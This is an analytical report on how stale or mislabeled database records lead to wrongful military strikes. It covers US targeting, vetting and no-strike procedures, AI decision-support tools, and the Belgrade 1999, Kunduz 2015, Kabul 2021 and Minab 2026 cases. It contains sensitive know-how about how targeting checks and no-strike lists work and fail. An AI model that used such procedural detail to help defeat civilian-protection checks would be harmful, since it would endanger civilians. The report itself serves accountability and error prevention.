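# Stale and mislabeled inputs in AI-assisted intelligence analysis

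## How a stored record becomes an intelligence judgment or a target

Intelligence analysts turn collected information, such as photographs, intercepted messages and informants' reports, into judgments that a government or commander can act on. Most of this work builds on the large stores of records that armed forces and intelligence agencies keep on places and people, such as what a building is for, who uses a telephone and when someone last checked. Analysts draw on these records years after a colleague wrote them, and AI software now helps search, match, rank and summarize them.

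A stale record was once correct but no longer matches the world. A mislabeled record gives a place, person or document the wrong identity or category, whatever its age. Either fault can lead to a strike on the wrong building. On 28 February 2026, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed scores of children. A preliminary US military inquiry traced the error to outdated target coding, according to press accounts summarized by Just Security, a law and policy journal. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated the use of old data as a failure to take feasible precautions.

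The best public documentation of how a record becomes a target comes from the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) covers the steps from nominating a target to maintaining the finished target list. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) described the 230-page manual when it became public that November, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) later aligned their general targeting doctrine with it. A companion instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), covers protected sites. The later edition of this instruction is classified, according to Defense Daily, so present practice may differ in detail.

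### From a photograph to an entry

The following example applies the real steps to an invented building. In May 2016 a satellite photographs a long, low structure on the edge of a foreign army's depot. An analyst sees trucks, earth banks and a double fence, and concludes that the army stores ammunition there. In 2019 the army moves the ammunition elsewhere, a wall goes up between the building and the depot, and the district health office opens a clinic in the building. No intelligence agency notices. In 2023 war looks likely, and planners begin to draw up a list of targets.

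The analyst's conclusion goes into the target database, the official record of facilities and their functions. In the American manuals, this is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) manages and has since worked to replace. Each entry holds an identification number, coordinates, a written description and a five-digit category code for the building's function. One office, the "responsible producer", controls the entry. Other staff who spot a mistake send that office a change request and wait for it to act.

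In this example, the analyst correctly identified an ammunition store, and the entry went stale in 2019. If the analyst had mistaken a grain store for an ammunition store, the entry would have been mislabeled from the start. The two faults need different remedies. A new photograph may expose a stale entry because something about the site has changed, but a mislabeled entry can remain uncorrected after any number of new photographs because the building still looks as it did when the analyst misread it.

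The same entry can also affect an intelligence judgment when no strike is planned. An analyst estimating how long the army could fight counts its ammunition stores, and the total is one too high because it includes the clinic. Readers of the estimate see only the total, not the entries behind it.

### Three dates

The as-of date is the date someone last observed a fact to be true. For the building, it is May 2016. The entry date is the date an analyst put the fact into the database, perhaps a month later. The review date is the date someone last checked the entry and left it unchanged, say in 2021.

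American practice only partly separates these dates. Each text remark in a target record opens with a "Date of Last Information". The Joint Chiefs of Staff define this as the date someone created or revised the remark, although the name suggests an as-of date. An analyst who writes a new remark in 2023 from the 2016 photograph therefore dates it 2023. The older date still appears in the list of sources and on the photograph itself, but the reader has to look for it there.

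A "reviewed" record also doesn't necessarily reflect a new observation of the site. In peacetime planning, staff must revalidate target graphics (annotated images of the site) at least every five years; in a crisis, they do so as quickly as possible before operations begin. A reviewer who finds a product still valid adds the word "REVALIDATED" and the day's date, and leaves the production date unchanged. The stamp is the same whether the reviewer compared the product with last week's imagery or just reread the file and found no reason to change it.

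In the manual's model folder for an imaginary communications station, most remarks are dated 23 April 2012, but the comments on the vetting refer to a graphic from July 2008. One remark puts the site about 37 kilometers west-northwest of "Main City", and another with the same date puts it 32.7 kilometers north-northeast. These discrepancies presumably come from careless editing of a teaching example and are not evidence about real folders. Still, a reader could not tell from the matching dates which location was right.

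### Nomination, vetting and validation

In 2023 a planner nominates the building, and staff open an electronic target folder. They take much of its content from the database, including the name, coordinates, and category code. If the target analyst finds the existing description adequate, nobody has to write another. Staff do write a new argument for striking the building, explaining what it does for the enemy, why that matters, and what the enemy would lose. They might write, "The army would lose a third of its ammunition in the province," but that claim relies on seven-year-old information. The database also has a field for intelligence gaps, meaning what analysts do not know about the site, but a folder can go forward with that field empty.

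In target vetting, the next step, intelligence staff check that the information behind a proposed target is accurate. The standard voters are the CIA, the DIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery and maps. They normally get ten working days for a batch of about twenty candidates, or 48 hours when a command asks for an expedited answer. Each agency can concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain.

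Someone should discover the clinic during vetting. The agencies vote on whether the building performs the function listed in the database, and an imagery analyst who pulls up a recent picture may well question the new wall. But the voting rules don't require a new observation. Each agency judges from the folder and the intelligence it already holds, and abstains if it holds nothing relevant. In the model folder, the NSA abstains and the vetting goes through. Three votes in favor can therefore all rest on the same photograph, and one of the voters, the DIA, manages the database that supplied the label. Commanders may also skip vetting, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against it.

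Target validation determines whether striking a target fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Operations staff and a legal adviser carry it out, first for planning and again before an attack. Once a building has been vetted as an ammunition store, they decide whether the force may and should strike an ammunition store of this kind. A lawyer can ask how old the picture is, but the validators' formal task starts from the function recorded in the target folder. If a clinic is mislabeled as an ammunition store, a legal opinion that is correct for an ammunition store won't protect it.

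Once the building is on a target list, staff should monitor it continually. They should vet it again only if they have observed a significant change in its function, so a change that nobody observes does not trigger new vetting. A second rule partly addresses this problem. Each joint force must set a currency requirement, which limits how old the information supporting a listed target's stated function can be. When the information passes that limit, the validation authority must be notified, and the target must be vetted and validated again before it can return to the list.

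On paper, this is the procedure's best defense against stale records. However, each force sets its own time limit, and the defense fails if staff count from a revision date instead of an observation date. People can also override it. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before the Minab strike, although the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts built in.

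### The no-strike list and approval

A no-strike list names protected places, such as hospitals, schools and embassies, and staff check targets against it. Clinics and schools belong to its most sensitive class, Category I. To start a list, staff search the target database for category codes such as 43420 for medical clinics or 49610 for ordinary schools. The building in the example still has a military code, so the search misses it. Staff then compare the no-strike list with the target lists, and repeat the comparison whenever any of the lists changes. The building is only on a target list, so the comparison finds no conflict.

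The check is therefore less independent than it looks. It can catch a site that appears on both lists, but not a wrong code that put the site on one list and kept it off the other. Later reviews may not help, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow commands to review only additions and deletions, on the grounds that staff have already verified the original entries.

Protected sites can also get onto the list in other ways. Government departments and coalition partners can report them, a DIA center maintains the data on medical facilities, and a command may add an unverified site at once if it seems to be at risk. If someone reports the clinic's coordinates, two entries will have the same location, and a careful analyst can ask why. Staff must also assume that a protected site inside a military base is still in protected use unless they confirm otherwise, but they can apply this rule only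 to sites they know about.

The most recent imagery is used late in the process, when an analyst estimates the harm a weapon would do to the surroundings. This imagery should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander grants a waiver and intelligence shows no sign of change nearby. The analyst uses it mainly to see what else is within the weapon's reach. In the 2015 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the method's first question to make clear that identifying the target is not primarily this analyst's responsibility, and a footnote states that the 90-day rule sets no standard for refreshing the database. The analyst may therefore have a recent picture of the clinic while its label dates from 2016. The analyst may notice patients at the gate and report the problem. If not, the building goes to the commander for approval on a prioritized list, with a folder that contains many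 recent dates.

### Where AI enters

Software can take part in nearly all these steps, and it does something different in each. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that critics should name the kind of system they mean, because an objection to one kind often doesn't apply to another. Most of the systems relevant here are decision-support systems, which gather, rank or summarize information for a person who decides.

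Object recognition comes closest to direct observation. A model marks vehicles, weapons or structures in an image, so a new image provides a new observation. The typical error is misidentification, such as labeling a water tanker as a missile launcher. Object recognition might help with the clinic by flagging the new wall, but it has little to detect when a building's use changes and its roof does not.

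Fusion and matching software joins information from many sensors and texts. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a Palantir platform that applies image and text analysis to satellite, radar and social-media data and can alert users when conditions they have set are met. Such software can mistakenly attach a report about one depot to the record of another. Ranking software orders the options for a planner. If it takes the category code as an input, a clinic with an ammunition store's code will score well for the same reason a real ammunition store would. Large language models, which vendors advertise as able to write clear and concise briefings, may invent details. They may also shorten "assessed in 2016 as ammunition storage" to "ammunition store", which adds nothing false but removes the only clue to the record's age. The US military's Maven Smart System combines several of these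 functions.

In principle, an analyst can tell an AI error from a fault in the record by correcting the record and running the software again. If the clinic is still in the ranking, the software has a fault of its own; otherwise, the error came from the record. The two are harder to separate once a model writes its conclusions back into the database, because an image it misreads then becomes a mislabeled record.

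Civilian engineers also encounter this problem. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners from nine organizations, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. Teams were responsible for individual data sources, models or checks, but nobody was responsible for the whole chain, and a defect could pass through several stages that looked correct before anyone noticed it. One team used its trained model to find bad labels by flagging items on which the model's error was unusually high. This found mistakes on a scale that human reviewers could not match. However, the model had learned from labels of the same kind, so it could miss errors that those labels had in common. The interviews are not evidence about military databases, but the structure is similar enough to suggest caution about using a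 model trained on category codes to find incorrect codes.

### How many old records are wrong

A short calculation shows why age matters even when every analyst was right at the time. Suppose that sites change use at a constant rate *h* a year. The chance that a site has not changed after *t* years is e^(−ht), so the chance that its record is wrong is

1 − e^(−ht).

If 0.2% of records become wrong each year, about 14 of 1,000 records last observed seven years ago would now be wrong. At 1% a year, about 68 would be. Both rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. The number of wrong records rises in proportion to the length of the list, so a staff that uses faster software to prepare three times as many targets from equally old records also takes in three times as many wrong ones, and its checks need to grow at the same pace. This is one way faster software can do harm without making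 any error of its own.

The time *t* is measured from the as-of date. If staff counted instead from a review two years ago that included no new observations of the sites, they would expect 20 wrong records at the higher rate, when the correct expectation was still 68. If someone had observed every site within the past year, the expected number would be at most 10.

Real rates of change differ from place to place. An airfield seldom becomes anything else, while a rented house may change hands every year. Some changes also make no difference to a strike decision, since an ammunition store that becomes an army garage is still a military building. The formula leaves out records that were mislabeled from the start, whose number does not grow with time. If 1% of the 1,000 entries were mislabeled, the expected number of wrong entries at the higher rate would rise from 68 to about 77. New photographs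 could clear most of the stale entries but leave all ten mislabeled ones.

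## Three mistargetings without AI: Belgrade 1999, Kunduz 2015 and Kabul 2021

Official inquiries have traced several of the best-known American targeting mistakes to people and procedures, with no AI involved. In Belgrade in 1999, the correct information was missing from every database that staff checked. In Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military had the information on file, but it did not reach the aircrew. In Kabul in 2021, analysts watched the target on live video for hours and saw a threat because they had already labeled it as one. Belgrade has the fullest public record because the head of the CIA and the deputy secretary of defense explained the mistake to Congress in open session.

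### An address without coordinates

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999 to stop repression by Yugoslav forces in Kosovo. Shortly before midnight on 7 May, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in New Belgrade. The CIA had nominated the building as a target after misidentifying it as the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a state agency that bought and sold arms. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured at least 20 people, according to the BBC's *The night the US bombed a Chinese embassy*.

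The CIA usually advised on which kinds of target mattered, but this time it assembled the whole target folder, including the coordinates, according to its director, Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*. Dumbaugh (2000), in *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*, told Congress that this was the only target the agency selected in the 78-day campaign. A small office that tracked the spread of missiles and unconventional weapons nominated the target. It had no experience of targeting or of the Balkans, according to a New York Times investigation summarized by the media watchdog FAIR in *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*. The agency's Balkan specialists followed the electronic discussion of the target but did not join in. The CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999) says they knew nothing that would have let them correct the mistake.

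The office had a street address for the directorate, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, which was probably right. But a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates, and none of the three maps on hand showed the directorate. Two were commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996. The third was a 1997 American government map with no street numbers. It put the Chinese embassy at its old address across the river and showed an unidentified building where the embassy now stood.

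An intelligence officer therefore estimated the position. Pickering, the diplomat who had to explain it in Beijing that June, gives the clearest description in *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*. The officer started with three landmarks whose addresses were known: the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the Serbian Socialist Party's headquarters, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer then drew a line across the map from each landmark to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that the house number was the same at both ends.

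This works only if parallel streets number their buildings from the same end, at the same pace, and with odd and even numbers on the same sides. In New Belgrade several of these assumptions were false, and the method led to a building on a side street about 300 meters from the real headquarters. Soldiers learn such techniques to locate distant objects roughly, and a 300-meter error may not matter for that purpose, but here the estimate was used to aim a weapon precise enough to hit one building and leave its neighbors standing.

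The bomber went to the wrong place because the directorate's entry was mislabeled, and the checks did not reveal that the embassy was there, because its entry had been out of date since the embassy moved in 1996.

### What the folder left out

The CIA reviewed the nomination at three meetings, but nobody at any of them presented the method used to locate the target or asked about it. The location was an estimate from hotel addresses, yet the folder went forward with precise coordinates and no warning about how rough they were, so the estimate looked the same as a surveyed position. Both Tenet and Pickering said the location "took on the mantle of fact".

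The omission mattered because of how the Pentagon divided its work. *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (Hamre, 1999), by the deputy secretary of defense, explains that officers at the approval stage asked whether the directorate was a legitimate target, what its loss would do to the Yugoslav war effort and how to limit the damage around it. They did not normally ask whether the coordinates were right, because they took that to be settled. Hamre thought that senior officers would have objected if the folder had named the method. If so, one line stating the method might have stopped the strike, even though nobody at the approval stage knew where the embassy was.

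The CIA sent the folder to the Pentagon and, for information, to its own representative at European Command, the American headquarters running the air war. European Command took it up, and it came back to Washington looking like a finished package from the field. According to FAIR's summary, the analyst had also filled in a form downloaded from a Pentagon computer, which made the proposal look more advanced than it was. Other agencies in Washington never gave it the review they should have, and Tenet told the committee that "everybody assumed someone else would validate it."

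### Why the checks failed together

Staff checked the target by searching several databases for embassies, hospitals, schools and places of worship near the coordinates. They did not find the embassy because every database still placed it about four miles away. A week after the bombing, Tenet named three of the faulty databases in a message to staff, which the CIA (1999) later released. The three databases belonged to the Defense Intelligence Agency, European Command and the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which made the military's maps.

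The three databases had not been built independently, as Pickering told the Chinese government, and the old address had been copied from one to another. The target database and the no-strike list were not independent of each other either, so comparing them could not expose the error. European Command's review was even narrower. Its staff compared the coordinates on the target's data sheet with those a mapping-agency analyst had entered in the database. This could catch a typing mistake, but it couldn't show that the original position was wrong.

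Some simple arithmetic shows how much protection this costs. Suppose a check misses one error in ten. If three such checks are independent, all three miss an error with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. If instead all three consult copies of one file, and that file is wrong in one case out of ten, they all miss the error together, and the probability is still 10%. Out of 1,000 wrong targets, the independent checks would let one through and the copied checks 100. The paperwork would look the same in both cases, with three approvals on each folder.

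Even partial sharing does most of the damage. Let *s* be the share of cases in which all three checks depend on the same file. The chance that an error gets past them is then

0.1*s* + 0.001(1 − *s*).

If the checks share a file in only a fifth of cases, about 2.1% of errors get through, roughly twenty times as many as with full independence. A fourth check of the same kind would lower that only to about 2.0%. An outside check can help more even if it is much less accurate than the others. If three checks all copy the same file, adding one person who knows the city and spots just half of the errors cuts the failure rate from 10% to 5%. These rates are invented for illustration, but the comparison does not depend on the exact numbers. Intelligence analysts know the same problem in written reports as circular reporting, which makes one source look like several.

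In the Belgrade case, several sources could have supplied the outside check. The embassy's address was in the phone book and the diplomatic list. American officials had visited the building, and some CIA employees knew where it was. Investigators also found a 1997 intelligence report with the correct address, which no one had entered in the databases because the report was mainly about something else.

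Tenet said embassies got little attention because analysts built the databases to catalog targets, and that maintenance was often the first work cut when money or staff ran short. One agency had told committee members that Yugoslavia had been a low intelligence priority until shortly before the war. Tenet rejected this, but allowed that database upkeep might not have shared the region's high priority. The CIA's leadership already knew of the weakness. Hess (2000) reported in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* that a secret strategy document by Tenet had called for accurate and current databases in March 1999, two months before the bombing.

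Satellite pictures might also have provided an independent check, but intelligence officials argued that nothing in them marked the building as an embassy. In the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999), one official said that the building fitted the general description of a headquarters and that its fence proved nothing, because many Yugoslav targets had fences. A visitor on the ground would have seen a bronze plaque, a large red flag and a green-tiled roof in an East Asian style. A senior intelligence official later told the New York Times that any imagery expert should have seen that the building was not a warehouse or a Serbian government building.

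The officials' defense and this criticism are easier to reconcile if the analysts were checking whether the picture was consistent with a headquarters, as a picture of an embassy would be. When planners reviewed the possible harm to the surroundings, they also took the target's label for granted. At the Tenet hearing, Hamre recalled that they had noticed a sports facility nearby and chosen to attack at midnight, when it would be empty.

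Tenet called the databases the "critical linchpin" and argued that a correct entry for the embassy would have exposed the mistake. He was very likely right about the embassy, but a reporter at the Pentagon briefing pointed out that the building could have been something else. If the officer's lines had led to an ordinary office block, it would not have been on any list of protected sites, and the bombs would have hit the wrong building. Better embassy records would not have fixed the officer's faulty method.

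For the same reason, Hamre's reassurance that the system had worked for 99.9% of targets deserves some caution. Hamre counted one target misidentified during development out of more than 900, but the Pentagon had listed 30 cases of unintended damage and had not yet determined whether human or mechanical error caused 14 of them. Bombing an embassy also draws a government complaint within hours, whereas a strike on the wrong warehouse might never have been recognized as an error.

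### A doubt that arrived too late

One intelligence officer came close to stopping the strike. The officer was not involved in the targeting and learned of the nomination by chance, but remembered information from a few years earlier that placed the directorate a block away. On 4 May the officer telephoned a counterpart at the task force in Naples to report the discrepancy. Further information that evening supported this, but the officer left for two days of training without passing it on, unaware that the building was on the list for attack.

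The officer returned on the afternoon of 7 May and found that the strike was set for that night. The officer could not reach the first contact in Naples, and a second officer there took the call and said the aircraft was already on its way. The people in Naples later recalled hearing that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. According to FAIR's summary, The New York Times dated the doubts earlier, to eight days before the bombing, and reported that six more images from the mapping agency had convinced the officer that the building was not the directorate. Officers in Naples told the newspaper that the caller had not made the problem sound serious enough.

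Hamre noted that the headquarters had the authority to stop a strike and had used it on other occasions when odd information turned up late. In this case, the caller had no formal role and could say only that this might be the wrong building, not that it was an embassy, while the folder had exact coordinates and several approvals. If the folder had shown low confidence in the location from the start, the headquarters would have had more reason to take a vague doubt seriously.

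### The claim that the bombing was deliberate

China rejected the American explanation, and in October 1999 Britain's Observer and Denmark's Politiken published a different one. *Nato bombed Chinese deliberately* (Sweeney, Holsoe and Vulliamy, 1999) cited senior military and intelligence sources who said that NATO had caught the embassy transmitting signals for the Yugoslav army and had then removed it from the list of prohibited targets. The article said that three other NATO officers, also unnamed, had confirmed this. According to the news site Scoop, one of them, a flight controller in Naples, told the reporters that the no-strike map had shown the embassy at its correct new address. If that is right, a stale record does not explain the bombing, as the official account claims.

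Several facts give the claim some support. Holsoe told the BBC that the investigation was prompted by Tenet's remark that the building had no flags or markings, because the embassy had them. American officials said afterward that the building had been China's main intelligence-collection site in Europe. Berwald (2025), in *Discourses of Sociotechnical Error and Accuracy in U.S. and PRC News Media*, cites a June 1999 New York Times article in which unnamed Pentagon officials said the damage was at the embassy's intelligence center. NATO also never went back to bomb the directorate's real headquarters, although it was supposedly important and the war continued for another month.

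The evidence that the strike was an accident is stronger. Official denials count for little, because governments would have issued them in either case. But Salon (2000) reported that William Arkin, a Human Rights Watch consultant who had studied the bombing sites and sharply criticized NATO's campaign, also concluded that the strike was accidental. FAIR objected that Arkin had interviewed only American air staff, while the newspapers' sources were mostly European. That objection applies less to the New York Times reporter Steven Lee Myers, who drew on leaked documents and more than 30 interviews in Washington and Europe. He found no evidence that the strike was intentional, and he found more blunders than officials had admitted. Myers later said in the Columbia Journalism Review's *NATO bombed a Chinese embassy* (2024) that no other journalist had since matched the original claim.

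Pickering's argument from motive also has some force, because Washington wanted China's support in the UN Security Council to end the war, and bombing its embassy put that support at risk. This is evidence against an order from the top, but weaker evidence against a few people acting on their own. Spying at the embassy would be a motive, but it does not show that whoever chose the coordinates knew the embassy was there. The flight controller's account of the map is direct evidence on that question, but it rests on one unnamed witness. An accident is still a much better supported explanation, though Sweeney and Holsoe stood by their story in 2019.

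### What officials promised to change

According to *CIA-Embassy* (Swan, 2000), the CIA dismissed one mid-level employee and disciplined six others in April 2000. The promised reforms addressed both the stale record and the mislabeled one. To keep records current, the military and mapping agencies set up faster procedures for urgent database updates, all government agencies were to report when a foreign embassy moved or opened, and in future wars Washington would ask other governments where their buildings were. To prevent mislabeling, Hamre wanted target folders to state how analysts had located a target and how confident they were, with a higher standard for a city office than for an oil refinery, which is hard to mistake for anything else.

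Tenet went further and promised that people who knew a city, such as intelligence officers and defense attachés who had served there, would have to sign off on what a satellite picture was supposed to show. This is the outside check from the arithmetic above. Hamre immediately pointed out that the military had handled 2,000 strikes a night in the 1991 Gulf War, and no one could find a knowledgeable person for each. The two agreed that such people should at least help compile the no-strike list.

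Later American manuals only partly fix the problem. Other governments and departments can report protected sites, much as Tenet had promised, but the no-strike list still starts from the target database's category codes. Outdated coding was again at issue in Minab in 2026.

### Kunduz: a hospital on the list

In Kunduz, the American military's no-strike list correctly included the trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The charity had given American forces the hospital's coordinates days before the attack. In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship nevertheless fired on the hospital for about half an hour, killing 42 people.

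US Central Command's investigation, released with redactions in April 2016, found a series of failures that kept the no-strike list from reaching the crew. The crew took off more than an hour early to help troops who were reportedly under attack, without the usual briefing or the no-strike data for the area. In flight, an equipment failure cut off the aircraft's electronic messages and its video link to headquarters, so the crew could not easily receive the missing data.

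Afghan forces wanted the gunship to hit an Afghan intelligence compound that the Taliban had seized, and the crew received the right coordinates. But the crew believed someone had fired a missile at them and had moved to a more distant orbit, where the aiming system was less accurate. The coordinates now led the sensors to an open field more than 300 meters from the compound. The crew looked for a large building nearby that matched the description they had heard over the radio, and chose the hospital. When the aircraft moved closer again, the system pointed to the correct compound, but by then the crew trusted the description more than the coordinates.

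Headquarters could still have caught the error. About a minute before firing, the crew sent headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. The hospital was on the no-strike list that headquarters had, but nobody noticed the match. The charity telephoned an American officer about twelve minutes into the attack. The military took about another quarter of an hour to understand what was happening, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

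The database repairs promised after Belgrade could not have prevented this attack. The hospital's entry was current and correctly labeled, but the people who needed it either did not have it or did not look it up in time. Automatically comparing the crew's coordinates with the list would have helped if the result had reached the crew within that minute. The military disciplined 16 people and concluded that the attack was not a war crime, because no one had meant to hit a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières considered the military's inquiry into its own conduct insufficient and continued to call for an independent one.

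### Kabul: eight hours of video

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a Kabul courtyard. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and American forces had received intelligence warnings of another attack, possibly with a white Corolla.

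The military had plenty of recent information in this case. It followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours after the car stopped at a place that analysts associated with the Islamic State's Afghan branch. They watched people load containers that they took for explosives but that most likely held water. They also saw someone hand over a computer bag, and a bag had featured in the airport attack. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and presented the findings that November. He blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law.

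The containers and the bag looked suspicious only because analysts already suspected the car. If an aid worker is as likely as a bomber to load heavy containers into a car, seeing it happen should not change the estimated risk, and neither should seeing ten such things. Hours of video can still feel like many separate confirmations. Analysts who count each sighting as further evidence of guilt repeat the mistake of the Belgrade databases, because the sightings all depend on one assumption, just as the databases all depended on one copied address.

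The video also showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch. The people controlling the strike missed the child, and Said thought this would have been easy to do in real time. Among other things, he recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to challenge the prevailing interpretation. This would work only if they watched the video before anyone told them what the car was.

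## The Minab school strike of 2026: how an old record stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. An American analyst had noticed years earlier that the building had become a school, but the target database still listed it as a military site, and planners worked from the database. The failure was similar to the one in Kunduz, where the US military had a correct record of the hospital but the aircrew never saw it.

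Anyone can examine the satellite images, the videos and the school's website, but nearly everything known about the record itself comes from officials who spoke anonymously, because the Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October 2026. Several reports also share the same sources. CNN's report of 7 July on the bypassed warnings cited three people, and it was retold by The New Arab, Common Dreams, the Turkish site Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) and the Chinese news agency Xinhua's Yuan (袁, 2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. 25 U.S. Senate Democrats (2026) and one of their number, Kaine (2026), writing separately, also relied on press accounts in letters to the Pentagon that July. Treating these articles and letters as independent confirmation would be circular reporting.

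### A base building becomes a school

The school shared a block with a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces separate from the regular army. The school building was once part of the base, and a 2013 satellite image shows both in one compound. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) used satellite images, analyzed by the newspaper and outside experts, to date the wall between them to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. In 2022 more walls went up around a neighboring building that is now a medical clinic.

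The New York Times (2026) also found in the images that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The school's exact opening date is still unclear, but a satellite image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, shows dozens of children playing in the yard.

An internet search would also have found the school. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documented its online presence, and the Pentagon declined to comment. A teachers' union representative told AP that more than 30 Iranian schools had the same name and served families close to the Revolutionary Guard or other state institutions. Such ties did not make the school in Minab a lawful target. Some of its pupils were children of officers at the base, and others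 came from the surrounding area, where most people belong to the Baluch minority.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* described the changes visible in overhead imagery as subtle, while the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* maintained that the site was unmistakably a school. Semafor's description is fair for some of the features individually, because a military base can also have an inner wall or a sports field. Together, the features are harder to reconcile with a base, especially the public entrances and the missing watchtowers. An analyst who compared an image from 2013 with one from 2017 would have had good reason to ask what the building was now used for.

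Officials have given different accounts of how the database labeled the building. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the "target coding" supplied by the DIA marked it as a military target. One person told The Washington Post that it was listed as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether officials had confused the two. If the entry described part of a naval base, it was correct until about 2015 and then became stale. It may have been mislabeled from the start if it read "factory". A stale record is the better-supported explanation because every account of the preliminary findings mentions outdated data, but confirming it would require seeing the entry.

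### The note of 2019

The most detailed account of the analyst's note is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times carried and The Decoder summarized in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Bloomberg reported that in 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. The senators' letter, citing press reports, adds that the analyst thought the site had changed from a naval facility into a school.

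A US official with knowledge of the inquiry gave AP much the same account. One analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but the information did not spread widely enough among military and intelligence staffs to reach the people developing targets. This official may be one of Bloomberg's sources, so the two accounts may not be independent. The New Arab's summary of the CNN report says a surveillance tool detected the changes and does not mention an analyst. Harici's summary of the same report says an analyst noticed them using the tool, which fits the other accounts better.

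The usual way to correct an entry is to send a change request to the office that controls it. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the office controlling the Minab building's entry was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war.

No published account establishes whether the analyst sent such a request. If the analyst did and nobody acted on it, the responsible office failed. If the analyst thought the note was enough, the fault lies more with a tool that accepted a correction without passing it to anyone who could make it. Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns. He also wrote that the analyst's concerns "were ignored" and that American intelligence had warned that the school should come off the list. Both statements go further than the press accounts.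 Commanders could not have ignored a note that never reached them, and an analyst who records a change has not necessarily recommended removing a target.

After 2019, staff reviewed the site several more times, but nobody updated the entry. Kaine described these reviews as revalidations. If he is right, they would have given the entry newer review dates without changing its as-of date, making the record look better maintained than it was. The public doesn't know what the reviewers examined. Any who looked at new imagery missed what the analyst had noticed, and any who only reread the database could not have seen the note.

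In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, another official explained that once analysts have entered a building as a possible target, staff might not review it again until they consider a strike. This need not contradict the account of repeated reviews, because the official was describing what the process permits, and the Minab site may have received more than the minimum attention.

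Estimates of the material's age also differ. CNN's sources said the information on the neighboring base was more than ten years old, while The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. Both figures could be right if the label was older than the image. An image from 2019 would already have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area. If planners had that image, they were looking at a school labeled as a military site, and a newer image would have helped only if someone had asked whether the label was still correct. In Belgrade, too, analysts had a picture of the building but misidentified it.

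### A database from the 1980s

The American target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in information by hand. In the mid-2010s, according to The Decoder, some of its target data for Syria was already 10 or 20 years old. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, so planners can be using worse records than the ones analysts keep elsewhere.

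The DIA plans to replace MIDB with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which is supposed to automate much of this work. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in MIDB. In July 2026 the changeover was years behind schedule and official targeting data still depended on MIDB, although MARS already held some information on Iranian targets. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson did not address them directly and pointed to the thorough work of the assigned analysts.

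If MARS had been finished and connected to the analyst's tool, the 2019 note might have appeared beside the entry it contradicted, though someone would still have had to decide which was right. Finishing MARS would have helped less with the warnings, because both systems already indicated, according to CNN's sources, that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use.

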